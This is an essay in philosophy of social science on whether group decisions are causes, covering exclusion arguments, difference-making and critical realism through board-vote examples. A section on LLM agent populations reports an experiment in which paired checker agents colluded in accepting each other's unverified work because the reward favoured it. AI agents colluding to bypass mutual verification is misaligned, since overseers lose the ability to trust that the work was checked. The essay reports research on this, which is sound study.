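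In *Causation and causal explanation*, List extends this approach to social systems and describes his work with Spiekermann on holism as structurally similar. The theorem can apply beyond minds because it needs only a property, a realizer, an effect and an ordering of possible worlds. For a company, the relevant evidence would include whether managers have carried out earlier decisions whoever voted for them, and whether plants stay open when the board votes to keep them open.

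List and Menzies limit their analysis to deterministic systems and to properties that are either present or absent, although they think it could be extended to probabilities. They also set aside backup causes. If a regulator would have shut the plant had the board voted to keep it open, the board's decision fails condition 2, even though the staff closed the plant on the board's orders. Handling such cases would require a more complicated definition of difference-making.

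## Objections to the difference-making reply

List and Menzies's reply to Kim works only if causes are difference-makers in their sense. Most critics attack that assumption, usually because of downwards exclusion. Many philosophers who accept that the board's decision is a cause of the plant's closure cannot believe that the exact list of votes isn't one too.

### The realizer's loss of status

Pettit objects that the account treats the realizer, the exact list of votes, like properties that plainly have less to do with the effect. One such property, more abstract than the decision, is the fact that the board held a vote at all. The list makes no difference to the closure because other lists would also have closed the plant, and the fact that a vote was held makes none because the vote could have gone the other way. If only difference-makers are causes, the list is as irrelevant as the bare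 fact of a vote. Yet the board decided to close the plant *because* its members voted as they did, so it seems odd to count the decision as a cause but not the votes that made it up.

List and Menzies can reply that the two properties fail for different reasons. The list guarantees the closure, and so is at least causally sufficient for it, whereas the bare fact of a vote does not. How much this helps depends on what "causally sufficient" means, and both of the obvious readings have drawbacks.

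On the weaker reading, the list of votes is sufficient for the closure if the closure was bound to follow from it in the circumstances. But this does not give the list a causal role, just as a man's contraceptive pills play no role in his not becoming pregnant. It is then hard to see how the decision closed the plant if the votes that made it up contributed nothing. On the stronger reading, the list is sufficient because it brings the closure about. In that case, some causing is not difference-making, and Kim can say that he meant this kind all along.

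Pettit thinks the program model answers Kim more simply, because on that model the list produces the closure while the decision programs for it. List and Menzies would do better to keep the weaker reading and point out that some less detailed fact about the votes may still make a difference, so the members need not be idle even if their exact list is excluded.

### Does downwards exclusion violate closure?

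*Mental Causation and Exclusion* (Bermúdez and Cahen 2015) argues that downwards exclusion contradicts causal closure, the principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical *cause*. If a woman's intention causes her hand to move and excludes the intention's neural realizer as a cause, the movement no longer has its most plausible physical cause. List and Menzies expect most higher-level causes to be realization-insensitive, so exceptions to closure would be widespread. Bermúdez and Cahen consider three ways to avoid this problem and reject them all.

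Menzies accepted the exceptions to closure, writing that physical effects "need not always have physical difference-making causes". List and Spiekermann likewise treat closure as a contingent principle that holds in some causal systems and fails in others. Bermúdez and Cahen reply that closure is the main reason for being a physicalist.

Menzies could instead weaken closure, so that every physical effect needs only a sufficient physical event, whether or not that event counts as a cause. The neural state meets this condition. But Bermúdez and Cahen ask what would then explain the movement. If the intention explains it, physics alone cannot explain every physical event. If the neural state explains it, the explanation does not support the usual counterfactual, that the movement would not have occurred without that state. On Menzies's view, the hand would still have moved without that exact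 neural state.

The remaining option is to say that mental causes are always realization-sensitive, so their realizers are causes too. Then the hand would have stayed still if a slightly different neural state had realized the same intention. Bermúdez and Cahen doubt that such a state could realize the same intention if its causal role is what makes something an intention. This option also rules out multiple realization in our world and nearby ones, but multiple realization was the reason for thinking the intention distinct from the neural state.

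These difficulties are serious for a theory of mind but matter less for a board. The exclusion argument about boards requires only local sufficiency, which downwards exclusion does not undermine.

The argument about minds also has a gap. Bermúdez and Cahen infer that because the intention is distinct from its neural realizer, it is distinct from every physical antecedent of the movement. But a less specific physical property than the exact neural state could also have made the difference. In the monkey experiment, as Weslake describes it in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, the monkeys' intentions correlated with an *aggregate* pattern of firing, which is as much a neural property as the exact sequence. If that pattern made the difference, the reach had a physical difference-maker. The equivalent for the board is the fact that at least three members voted yes. A difference-maker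 of this kind would save closure, but it would make it less clear what the board contributes.

### Must a cause be proportional?

McDonnell, in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, argues that List and Menzies are wrong to make proportionality a condition on causation. Ordinary causal claims seldom meet it. We say that the dog's bark woke the baby, although a slammed door would have done so too, and that hemlock killed Socrates, although other poisons would have. List and Menzies could answer that these claims are false only if a substitute would have taken the cause's place. McDonnell replies that the pigeon example does not specify what colour the target would have been if it had not been crimson, yet List and Menzies concluded that its being crimson was not the cause.

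Backup causes are a harder problem. Suppose a girl throws the only rock within reach and breaks a window. If she hadn't thrown it, a boy who never misses would have. Philosophers of causation agree that her throw broke the window, but the window would have broken without it, so her throw fails condition 2. The fact that *a child* threw the rock meets both conditions, and on List and Menzies's account it excludes her throw as a cause. List and Menzies had set backup causes aside, but McDonnell thinks any plausible theory should handle this case, since older theories do.

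One standard remedy is to hold the boy's inaction fixed while we ask what would have happened without the girl's throw. But if we hold substitutes fixed here, we need a reason not to do the same with realizers. If we hold fixed the no votes of the board's third and fifth members, who might have helped form a different majority, eight profiles remain. The plant closes only in the actual one, so the exact list makes a difference after all.

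Another remedy, which Lewis used, is to count something as a cause if a chain of dependence connects it to the effect. The rock's position halfway to the window depended on the girl's throw, and by then the breaking depended on the rock's being there. Each link may be proportional even though the throw is not proportional to the breaking. But anyone who adopts this remedy accepts causes that are not proportional to their effects, and so can no longer dismiss the exact list as a cause merely because it is too specific.

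Weslake traces the trouble to List and Menzies's requirement that the effect be absent in *all* relevant situations where the cause is absent. Woodward and others in the tradition to which List and Menzies appeal require only that *some* alternative to the cause would have removed the effect. For example, if nobody waters a houseplant and it dies, the "all" test implies that the lack of water did not cause its death, because far too much water would also have killed it. The "some" test correctly counts the lack of water as a cause, because a moderate amount would have saved the plant.

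On the "some" test, both the decision and the exact list caused the plant to close. The list has 31 alternatives, and 16 of them would have kept the plant open. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*, show that this result is general. Suppose that removing a higher-level property would remove an effect. To remove the property, one has to remove every possible realizer, including the actual one. So there is a change that removes both the actual realizer and the effect, which makes the realizer a cause as well. Closure then holds, and the exclusion principle is what fails. (Whether a change that alters both properties at once is a fair test of either is a question that later versions of the exclusion argument exploit.)

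Weslake also argues that whatever is causally sufficient for an effect is a cause of it. If the list guarantees the closure whatever else happens, the list must be different in any situation where the plant stays open. So if the plant could have stayed open, some alternative to the list makes a difference. This also answers Pettit, since a sufficient realizer no longer has the same status as the bare fact that there was a vote.

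Weslake thinks it is true both that the pigeon pecked because the target was red and that it pecked because the target was crimson. On this view, the first claim sounds better because we expect speakers to give the more informative explanation. If we know that redness mattered, we know more about which changes would have stopped the pigeon. The explanation also covers more situations, since it would still have held if the target had been scarlet. Weslake therefore treats proportionality as a measure of how good an explanation is.

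McDonnell agrees, and concludes that proportionality cannot help against exclusion because the exclusion argument is about causation, not explanation. McDonnell is right about proportionality, but the group's decision can count as a cause without it, because the decision passes the "some" test. Without proportionality, we lose only the claim that the decision excludes the list as a cause.

The "some" test has its own drawback, which is that it counts very many things as causes. The exact list of votes *together with the colour of the chair's tie* also guarantees the closure, and some alternatives to that combination would have kept the plant open. Weslake can reply that calling the combination a cause is true but unhelpful. That will not satisfy someone who wants "cause" to pick out what mattered, which is what List and Menzies's stricter test was meant to do.

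### How close is another list of votes?

On the stricter test, the result depends on which situations count as close. The earlier analysis of the board treated every changed vote as an equal departure from what happened. But if the two opponents have publicly sworn never to vote for closure, while the three supporters are wavering, it would be natural to count a change in an opponent's vote as, say, twice as large a departure as a change in a supporter's. If the supporters are the stubborn ones, we should do the reverse.

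| Ordering of the profiles | Closest profiles with a different list | Plant closes in | Does the list make a difference? | Does the decision? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All changes count equally | 5 | 2 of them | No | Yes |
| Opponents' changes count double | 3 | None of them | Yes | Yes |
| Supporters' changes count double | 2 | Both of them | No | Yes |

The votes, the rule and the staff's behaviour are the same in every row. The rows differ only in how easily certain people might have changed their minds, yet this difference determines whether the decision excludes the list as a cause.

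Jäger uses the pigeon example to raise the same difficulty. Suppose a box holds one crimson disk and one blue disk, and the experimenters happen to draw the crimson one. If the disk hadn't been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked. So the disk's being crimson makes a difference by List and Menzies's test, although the exact shade still seems superfluous. Weslake claims that our judgement about the pigeon stays the same whichever colour we suppose the target would otherwise have been. If so, that judgement does not depend on the counterfactual in List and Menzies's test.

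Defenders of the reply could accept the result. If the opponents would never have changed their votes and any supporter might have, then any likely change to the list would have saved the plant, which is useful to know for anyone lobbying the board. But it is strange that whether the list helped to cause the closure should depend on how stubborn the people who voted against it were.

The decision is much more secure as a difference-maker than the list. The staff carry out any majority decision, so the plant closes in all 16 profiles with a majority for closure and in no others. The decision therefore passes both conditions whichever of the 32 profiles are closest, which is why the last column is the same throughout.

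The decision could still fail to make a difference if situations outside the 32 profiles count as close, such as one in which the board votes to close the plant and a court blocks the closure. Jäger's other objection applies here, because List and Menzies do not explain how large the innermost sphere of close situations should be. In the example of the woman who waves for a taxi, if the sphere is small, her general intention to wave and her specific intention to wave for a taxi both make a difference. If it is larger, only the specific intention does. If it is larger still, it includes occasions when she meant to wave for a taxi but a friend distracted her, and then neither intention makes a difference. Jäger also proves that whenever a property and its realizer both make a difference, we can add a world to the innermost sphere so that only one of them does.

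Ordinary usage doesn't seem to fix the size either. In Jäger's example, Anna bets Beth that the light would come on if she flicked the switch. She flicks it and the light comes on, so Beth cannot refuse to pay on the grounds that the wiring is bad and the light nearly failed. This suggests that when the supposition is true, people consider only what actually happened, as Lewis's strong centring requires. List and Menzies can answer that scientists in each field decide which disturbances to ignore, and an economist studying boards might reasonably leave out court orders. But their verdicts would then depend partly on the investigator's choice.

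Jäger's own theory keeps strong centring and replaces both conditions. A cause must be *required*, meaning that if any more general event that it guarantees had occurred without it, the effect would not have occurred. (Artificial disjunctions, such as "the target is red or has a worm on it", do not count as more general events.) A cause must also be *enough*, meaning that it is not guaranteed by any more specific event that is itself required. The exact list of votes is not required, because if the group had decided to close the plant by a different list of votes, the plant would still have closed, however stubborn the opponents are. "At least two members vote yes" is not enough, because the decision guarantees it and is required.

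This theory restores the revised exclusion principle that List and Menzies had refuted. If a cause is enough for its effect, no more specific fact that guarantees the cause is required for that effect, so no such fact can also cause it. The theory also implies that the decision is only part of the cause. The plant would have stayed open if the board had decided to close it and the manager had refused, so the closure required both the decision and a willing manager. Jäger accepts that a whole cause will be a long conjunction of this kind. For groups, it would usually combine a decision with facts about particular people, buildings and machines.

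Kertész (2019) argues in *The chances of higher-level causation* that the case for downwards exclusion tacitly treats realizers like shades of a colour, a comparison that Menzies himself rejected. Kertész also argues that autonomous higher-level causes are less common than List and Menzies claim. The comparison suits the board fairly well, since each list of votes has neighbours that differ from it by one vote, as crimson has neighbouring shades of red. It suits a company's hostile policy towards a rival much less well. If the company had not started a price war, it might have filed lawsuits instead or left the rival alone, and we can't tell from the policy alone which possibility was closer. So downwards exclusion may be hardest to establish for group attitudes with very varied realizers, which had seemed the best candidates for irreducibility.

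### The group, or a coarse fact about its members?

For groups, the fact that at least three members voted yes is a more serious rival cause to the decision than the exact list of votes. None of these tests can separate that fact from the decision as long as the voting rule is fixed. So the coarse property that List and Menzies's result favours can belong to the members as easily as to the group.

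A defender of the group might try to separate the board's decision from the fact that at least three members vote yes by letting the voting rule vary. Suppose the company nearly adopted a rule requiring four votes, so that meetings under that rule count as close possibilities. In one such meeting, three members vote yes and the plant stays open. "At least three members vote yes" then fails condition 1, but the decision still meets it, because the staff act on the board's decisions under either rule.

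But an individualist can amend the description to "enough members vote yes to satisfy the rule that they and the staff accept", which is again true exactly when the board decides to close. Such an amendment is always possible if group attitudes supervene on member-level facts, including the rule. Some condition on those facts, at worst a disjunction of all the realizers, will then hold exactly when the group has the attitude. So if a test for difference-making depends only on when properties are present, a group attitude can never pass it unless some member-level condition passes too.

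One response is that the decision and this condition are the same property, as List and Menzies's formal theory already implies. The two then can't compete as causes, and if the condition caused the closure, so did the decision. But the decision then has no causal powers beyond those of the board's members voting under a rule, so a nonreductive view of this decision is false. That is a small loss in the board's case, because a show of hands can be explained without an irreducible group.

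Someone who wants to keep a company's decision distinct from the pattern of its members' votes could say that the decision involves more, such as the company's commitment to act on it. But unless that commitment can vary while the facts about the members stay the same, the difference-making test still won't distinguish them, and any argument that they are distinct must rest on something else.

Identifying the hostile policy with the matching member-level condition is less of a problem than it seems. That condition is a wild disjunction of ways to harm the rival, so Jäger has to say whether such a disjunction is too artificial to be a cause. He argues that being in pain may be a disjunction of countless neural states and still be at least as natural as any one of them. The same could be true of a hostile policy, but showing this would require evidence that its different forms affect rivals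 in the same way.

If the evidence exists, the policy is a cause even if it is identical to the long disjunction, because the two would then be one property under two descriptions. But social scientists could use only one of the descriptions, so their explanations would be irreducible in practice even though the property would be reducible. This is close to the epistemological autonomy that List and Pettit claim for groups, but a holist who believes that groups have distinct powers wants much more.

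If causes are difference-makers, Kim's inference from "the votes were sufficient" to "the decision was not a cause" still fails. This holds on the "all" test, the "some" test and Jäger's theory, on which the decision is at least part of the cause. The claim that the decision *prevents* the exact list of votes from being a cause is much less secure, since it needs the stricter kind of difference-making and, on List and Menzies's version, a favourable ordering of the profiles. And if a board's five members vote once, we have no reason to attribute to the group anything more than a coarse fact about those five people.

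## When group attitudes survive a change of members

When a board's five members vote once, a coarse fact about those five people is enough to explain what follows. But many companies, courts and governments keep the same aims for decades while their members come and go. If a company's hostile policy towards a rival outlasts everyone who adopted it, an explanation that names those people cannot account for what the company does today. List and Menzies treat realization-insensitivity as a feature that only some systems have, so we can ask of any given group which changes would leave its attitudes and their effects in place.

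Whether an attitude survives a change of members is separate from whether its effects do. If someone new takes the fourth member's seat and votes no, the board keeps the plant open, so its decision to close does not survive. But the staff still do whatever the board decides, and its decisions are as realization-insensitive as before. In another case, a company keeps its hostile policy after the chief executive retires, but some managers stop acting on it because they had only ever been following her. List and Menzies's theorem is about an attitude's effects, not how long a group will hold it.

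### Three kinds of change

The facts behind a group attitude can change in at least three ways:

- The same members are in other states. The third member switches to yes, for example, and the vote becomes four to one.
- Other members fill the same roles. Someone new takes the fourth seat and also votes yes, so the votes are the same, seat by seat, but one of the people is different.
- The group uses another decision procedure. The company starts to require four votes, and the same three yes votes no longer amount to a decision to close.

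Switching the third member's vote tests whether the closure required that exact list of votes. Replacing the fourth member tests whether it mattered who held that seat. Changing the procedure tests whether the staff respond to the board's decision or merely to three yes votes.

A group can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, staff who know a board's five members personally might carry out whatever a majority of them decides, but ignore the board if strangers replaced them.

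### Individualism about facts, holism about explanations

List and Spiekermann use robustness of this kind to reconcile two camps in political science. Individualists explain political events by what individuals do and how they interact, whereas holists think states, institutions or cultures matter in their own right. List and Spiekermann accept both *supervenience individualism*, the view that facts about individuals and their interactions settle all the social facts, and *causal-explanatory holism*, the view that some causal explanations must cite social properties. The two are consistent because individuals' attitudes and behaviour can produce everything that happens in politics even if a description of them leaves out what matters for explaining it.

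On their account, social scientists need a non-individualistic explanation when three conditions hold:

1. We can describe the system both in terms of individuals and in terms of social properties.
2. Different arrangements of individuals can realize the same social property.
3. The causal regularity that involves the social property is robust to changes in how individuals realize it.

If the third condition fails, the effect depends on how individuals happened to realize the social property, and an explanation has to describe them.

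List and Spiekermann take their examples from ethnic conflict, social networks and international relations. On ethnic conflict, they cite James Fearon and David Laitin, who found that poverty and weak government predict civil war better than ethnic diversity does. This pattern is a candidate for holistic explanation if weak states are prone to insurgency whoever the potential rebels are. But if a war broke out only because of one leader's ambitions, the explanation has to mention him. In a social network, the pattern of ties can stay the same while different people occupy the positions, so a claim about how fast a habit spreads through a dense network may hold for many sets of people. In international relations, the observation that democracies rarely fight each other covers governments with very different leaders. But if a summit collapses because of what three negotiators said to each other,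 the explanation has to mention those negotiators.

The criterion works well against explanations that name particular people, but individualists often don't name anyone. An economist who explains a price rise by what a typical buyer would do has already allowed for any change of buyers. Likewise, an individualist could explain peace between democracies by saying that *whoever* holds elected office has reason to fear an unpopular war. That explanation is as robust as the holist's, and it is still about individuals, at least if holding elected office counts as a fact about them. So if an effect survives a change of members, that shows it doesn't depend on particular people, but its cause could still be a general fact about people in certain roles.

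### The treasurer's vote

The third condition can fail even on a board with a clear majority rule. Suppose the first member is the treasurer, and the staff trust her so much on money that they close the plant only if a majority votes for closure and she is in that majority. The first, second and fourth members vote yes, as before, and the plant closes.

The decision may still look like the difference-maker if only lists that differ by one vote count as relevantly similar, but not if lists two votes away also count. Among the lists one vote away, the only majorities for closure are the two in which one of the opponents has switched to yes. The treasurer votes yes in both, so the plant closes in both. But in two of the lists two votes away, the treasurer has switched to no and one of the opponents has switched to yes. The board has still decided to close the plant, by three votes to two, and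 the staff do nothing. So the decision fails the requirement that the effect be present whenever the cause is.

The table covers all 32 lists. If all of them count as relevantly similar, a difference-maker must have the same number in the first two columns and zero in the third.

| Candidate cause | Lists that fit it | Of these, lists that close the plant | Other lists that close the plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
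| The exact list of votes | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| A majority for closure | 16 | 11 | 0 |
| The treasurer votes yes | 16 | 11 | 0 |
| A majority for closure that includes the treasurer | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Only the last candidate passes. It is coarser than the exact list and finer than the board's official decision.

A defender of group causation can reply that the company's real procedure differs from the one in its articles. On List and Pettit's functional account, the group's decision is the state that guides what the company does, and here that state is a majority that includes the treasurer. This reply is fair, but it implies that the company's official records are a poor guide to its attitudes and that we can't identify a group's decision without first finding out what the staff respond to.

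We also need to know whether the staff defer to whoever is treasurer or to her in particular. The company could find out by moving her to an ordinary seat on the board and appointing a new treasurer. If the staff now wait for the new treasurer's vote, the regularity concerns the role and survives a change of people. If they still look to the old treasurer, the explanation should mention her under List and Spiekermann's criterion.

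Many groups with a dominant founder are a more extreme version of this case. Suppose the staff close the plant if and only if the founder, one of the five members, votes for closure. The board's decision will still match what the staff do in 22 of the 32 possible lists of votes. If the other members usually vote with the founder, it will match nearly every time. So a long record of a company carrying out its board's decisions is weak evidence that the decisions make a difference. The informative meetings are those at which the founder lost the vote, and there may not have been any. The founder's retirement is another test, but so much else tends to change at the same time that the result can be hard to interpret.

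### Stubborn newcomers

Researchers can rarely replace members of a human organization at will, let alone rerun its history. They can do both with groups of agents built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) also presents whether group attitudes survive such changes as a question of AI safety. When people deploy these agents in groups, the good behaviour of a single agent matters less than whether the group keeps behaving well as its members and their patterns of interaction change.

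Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how well a convention withstands newcomers who reject it. Their standard population had 24 agents, all running the same language model. At each step, the program paired two agents at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions, and its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a population. With three of the four models, populations settled on a single name within about 15 rounds, and populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

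The researchers then started populations in full agreement on one of two names and added a *committed minority*, agents that always used the other name. If the minority was large enough, the rest of the population switched. The size needed ranged from 2 per cent with Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 67 per cent with Llama-2-70b-Chat. Each model also had a stronger name, which populations were more likely to adopt when they started from scratch, and overturning it took a larger minority. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct populations abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. In controlled experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

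The gap between 2 and 67 per cent is too large for any general statement about how well conventions resist newcomers. The two extremes are not strictly comparable, since the Llama-3-70B-Instruct populations had 48 agents with a memory of only three interactions. In a population of 48, 2 per cent is a single agent. A convention that one stubborn newcomer can overturn is a poor candidate for a stable group attitude, even if every member follows it.

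Committed agents are also an unusually severe test, because they never learn. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) describes a milder test. Four GPT-4o agents shared a resource for three simulated months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximize its own profit. The share of runs in which the resource survived fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, and average survival fell from 9.3 to 6.6 months. But in at least one run the original agents talked the newcomer into harvesting less, so the group could still pass on its practice of restraint, even though the newcomer had weakened it.

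### Ordinary replacements

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied the effect of replacing a member with an ordinary one, rather than adding a hostile one, in pairs of agents that checked each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing a complete log, which was always too long to send. The reward nevertheless favored accepting, and many pairs drifted into accepting each other's unverified work. Cahyono saved 15 such histories for each of three models and restarted each one with different changes. To replace an agent, he wiped its memory, so that a fresh copy of the same model took over under the same name.

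The table gives the results after the reward stopped without notice.

| Percentage of acceptances in the next five episodes | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither agent replaced: both accept | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| One agent replaced: both accept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent replaced: the remaining agent accepts | 73 | 99 | 56 |
| One agent replaced: the newcomer accepts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
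| Both agents replaced: both accept | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The joint practice needed both of the agents that had developed it. This is partly a matter of definition, since mutual acceptance requires both agents to accept. A pair is like a board that needs unanimity, and larger groups might be less fragile. But the newcomers could have picked up the habit from their partners, and none did without the reward.

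When the reward continued, the practice often came back. With GPT-6-Luna, it formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. With Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. Pairs of new DeepSeek agents formed it every time, so keeping an old agent could not raise the rate. When Cahyono paired an old agent with a newcomer running a different model, the practice returned in 69 of 90 runs, while two new agents with the same mix of models formed it in 38 of 90.

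For DeepSeek, these figures are better explained by the reward, which creates the same practice in any pair, than by a group attitude that survives a change of members. Similarly, if a sales team keeps misleading customers after the company has replaced everyone on it, we should look at the bonus scheme before concluding that the team has an enduring aim. With the other two models, the old agent's memory clearly helped as well, but that memory belongs to one member rather than to the group.

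### What counts as the same member?

When a group's members are people, it's usually obvious whether one has been replaced. But an AI agent combines a model, a prompt that gives it a role or personality, and a memory, and researchers can change each separately.

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, did this with 50 agents that had no assigned task and could contact each other through a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. They first ran the simulation ten times from identical starting conditions. This amounts to putting the same members in other states, because chance gave the agents a different history each time. Of 37 measures of the group's structure and behaviour, 32 were stable across the ten runs. In every run, the agents began by contacting many others and ended with a few lasting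 partnerships. Pairs that recurred in at least five of the ten runs were 2.7 times as common as expected from how sociable each agent was.

Changing the members had mixed results. Agents running Llama 4 Scout formed broadly similar networks, while those running Gemini 3.8 Flash or GLM-4.5-Air formed more connections and kept more lasting partners. The same pairs recurred more often than chance would predict only with the original combination of model and personalities. Changing the procedure also affected the network, as agents restricted to the public feed formed larger cliques and more lasting partnerships. Most of the network's features therefore survived a new history, but several depended on the agents' model or how they could communicate. These features are patterns of contact, not beliefs or aims, so they are more relevant to group-level regularities than to group attitudes.

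Alisch and colleagues also swapped either memories or personality prompts between each of 20 agents and one agent with a strongly authoritarian personality. On a battery of personality tests, either swap moved the recipient about 60 per cent of the way towards the donor, with memory having a slightly larger effect. Because all 20 pairs involved the same authoritarian agent, the relative effects of memory and prompt might differ for other personalities. Still, an operator who keeps an agent's model and prompt but wipes its memory has replaced a good part of the member.

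Groups can also pass an attitude on to new members deliberately. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), the less successful half of the agents left after each generation, and the six newcomers' prompts included the survivors' strategies. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), newcomers had to infer the rules by watching others, and how well a rule lasted depended on the agents' lifespans and the type of rule. Newcomers had fewer examples to learn from when a rule applied only to a particular role, because only two of the six agents followed it.

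*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a procedure closer to the board's. Agents propose norms, vote for one and receive the winning norm before they next act. Like the board's minutes, this announcement makes the norm available to members who never voted for it. But whether a beneficial norm emerges still depends partly on the model and the prompt, so the announcement doesn't make the members interchangeable.

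### Are copies of one model robust or merely uniform?

Suppose a board consists of five people who think exactly alike. Its decision would stand if we replaced any of them with another like-minded person, and also if we abolished the vote and let one member decide. The board passes the test of substitution only because the replacement changes nothing relevant, and a fact about each member separately explains the outcome. The same applies to a group of agents that all run the same model, which might seem ideally robust because any agent can take another's place.

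Uniformity can also make a group less reliable. Suppose each of five members has a 10 per cent chance of voting the wrong way. A majority will be wrong about 0.9 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if the members are copies that always err together. Replacing one copy with another won't lower that rate.

A group that starts out varied can become uniform. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), each new agent inherited a slightly altered prompt from an existing agent. In the condition where agents came to use fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes), an average of 93 per cent of the final agents descended from a single founder, compared with 47 per cent when the market favoured accuracy and 32 per cent in a neutral condition. Such a population may have replaced every original member and still depend heavily on one founder's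 prompt.

Agents that share a model can behave differently, however, if their memories differ. In Cahyono's experiment, the newcomer was the same model as the agent it replaced but behaved in the opposite way, because it had no memory of the earlier episodes. Ashery and colleagues found that differences in memory also affect what a population of copies does. Given the names Q and M, a Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct agent with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By its third interaction, it chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, and whole populations came to favour M. One could predict this drift from how a single agent responds to each possible memory, which the researchers measured, though not from its first choice alone. The bias is therefore no evidence of a power beyond the members and their interactions.

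A more demanding test would replace some copies with agents that run a different model but have the same role and information, then check whether the group's attitude and its effects both persist. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) instead varies the network and the length of the agents' memories, which tests how far a convention depends on the procedure. Ashery and colleagues use only one model in each population and leave mixed populations to future work, so their thresholds describe how particular models respond to disagreement at least as much as how groups respond to it.

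## Critical realism and the causal powers of social structures

Jackson and Pettit concede to Kim that only the members' votes produce the plant's closure, while List and Menzies deny that a cause has to produce anything. Critical realists agree with Kim that causes produce their effects, but they reject his conclusion because they hold that an organised group is one of the things that produce effects. Critical realism began as a philosophy of science in Roy Bhaskar's work in the 1970s, and many social theorists have since adopted it.

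### Powers that may go unexercised

Bhaskar based his account of causation on how scientists experiment. A physicist who wants to know how gravity affects a feather drops it in a vacuum, because wind interferes in the open air. As the sociologist Dave Elder-Vass summarises the argument in *Collective Intentionality and Causal Powers*, such precautions make sense only if several causes jointly determine what happens outside the laboratory, and each keeps operating there even when others hide its effect. Bhaskar concluded that a cause is a tendency, which other causes may cancel, rather than a sequence of events that always repeats. He called these tendencies *causal powers* and held that a thing has them because of its structure.

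On this view, the board has the power to close the plant even in years when it never considers doing so, and even on a day when it votes for closure and a court blocks the order. This is an advantage over List and Menzies's test, on which the decision may stop being a difference-maker once court orders count as close possibilities. But someone could credit a group with any power at all and blame the lack of results on interference. Elder-Vass therefore looks for a plausible mechanism, meaning a process among the group's members that would produce the effect and depends on how they are related.

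Hansson Wahlberg (2013) reports in *Elder-Vass on the Causal Power of Social Structures* that critical realists tend to follow Bhaskar in arguing that social structures have effects and are therefore real. Rom Harré, whose theory of powers influenced Bhaskar, became a harsh critic of this use of it. Margaret Archer's version emphasises that people inherit structures from those who came before them and then, over time, maintain or change them, so a structure need not be the work of the people now living under it. But the exclusion argument is about a single moment. Old articles of association restrict today's board only because people now read and apply them, so Kim could accept Archer's history and still ask what the structure does today that those people don't. Elder-Vass, who presents his account as a refinement of Archer's, tries to answer this by explaining a structure's powers by its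 organisation at one time.

### From parts to powers

The account in Elder-Vass's book *The Causal Power of Social Structures* (2010) has four elements, which in the board's case are roughly these:

- Parts: the five members, together with the staff and equipment if we consider the whole company.
- Relations: the rules give each member one vote, and the staff accept the board's authority.
- Mechanism: the members vote, the chair counts, and the manager receives an order and carries it out.
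- Power: the organised whole can close the plant.

For Elder-Vass, a mechanism is a process among the parts of a whole, and the causal powers belong to the whole rather than to the mechanism. In a hi-fi system, for example, a laser reads the disc, an amplifier strengthens the signal and the speaker cone moves the air. The system can reproduce music, but none of its parts can do so alone, and neither can a box of disconnected parts.

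Elder-Vass calls a property *emergent* if no part has it and the full set of parts would lack it without "a structuring set of relations between them". A *resultant* property is one the parts would have even as an unstructured collection. The board's average age is resultant, since the five people would have the same average age if they had never met. His account therefore distinguishes the board's power to close the plant from its average age, which supervenience alone could not do.

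Elder-Vass distinguishes *relational emergence*, which the parts and their relations fully explain, from *strong emergence*, which nothing could explain even in principle. He claims only the relational kind for groups and doubts that the strong kind exists. His claim is far more modest than the older view, often ascribed to Comte, Hegel and Marx, that societies have powers that are independent of their members and override what the members do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly anyone now holds that view. But Elder-Vass still insists that when we explain a causal power "we do not explain it away" (quoted in Daniel Little, *Structures and structuration*, 2011).

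Organisations are his clearest example. Each role in an organisation is a set of norms about how its holder should act towards colleagues and outsiders. A shop assistant can sell a television that belongs to the company, and the customer who hands her the money correctly believes that he is paying the company. If she didn't work there, saying the same words in the same shop would not sell the television.

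The norms themselves depend on another kind of group, the *norm circle*, which consists of the people who endorse and enforce a particular norm, for instance by praising those who follow it and criticising those who don't. Elder-Vass denies that the norm itself has any causal power. People tend to comply because they learn from experience that others will reward them if they do and penalise them if they don't. Members of the circle are also more willing to enforce the norm because they expect support, even if they have only a vague idea of who would provide it or think it comes from God or the nation. Someone who held the same opinion about how people should behave but expected no support might never speak up.

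The example of the board already depends on a norm circle, because one of its premises is that the staff carry out whatever a majority decides. On Elder-Vass's account, they do so partly because enough people around them would object if a manager ignored a vote.

He does not tie a group's powers to its attitudes, as his other examples make clear.

| Group | What the members share | Power of the group |
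| --- | --- | --- |
| Norm circle | A vague sense of acting with others' support | Makes people more likely to follow a norm |
| Queue | An unspoken but fairly clear acceptance of taking turns | Gives people access in order, with little conflict |
| Company | Anything from strong commitment to its goals to almost none | Does what its organised roles make possible, such as selling goods |
| Market | No collective intention | Produces growth, inflation, booms and crises |

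A company can pursue profit even when many of its employees only want a salary and an easy day, as long as they perform their roles. This fits List and Pettit's view that a group's aims can differ from its members' aims. But a market has causal powers and no aims, so causal powers are no evidence that a group has attitudes. Even if Elder-Vass is right that organised groups cause things, it takes a further argument to show that their beliefs and decisions do.

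### Organised and unorganised members

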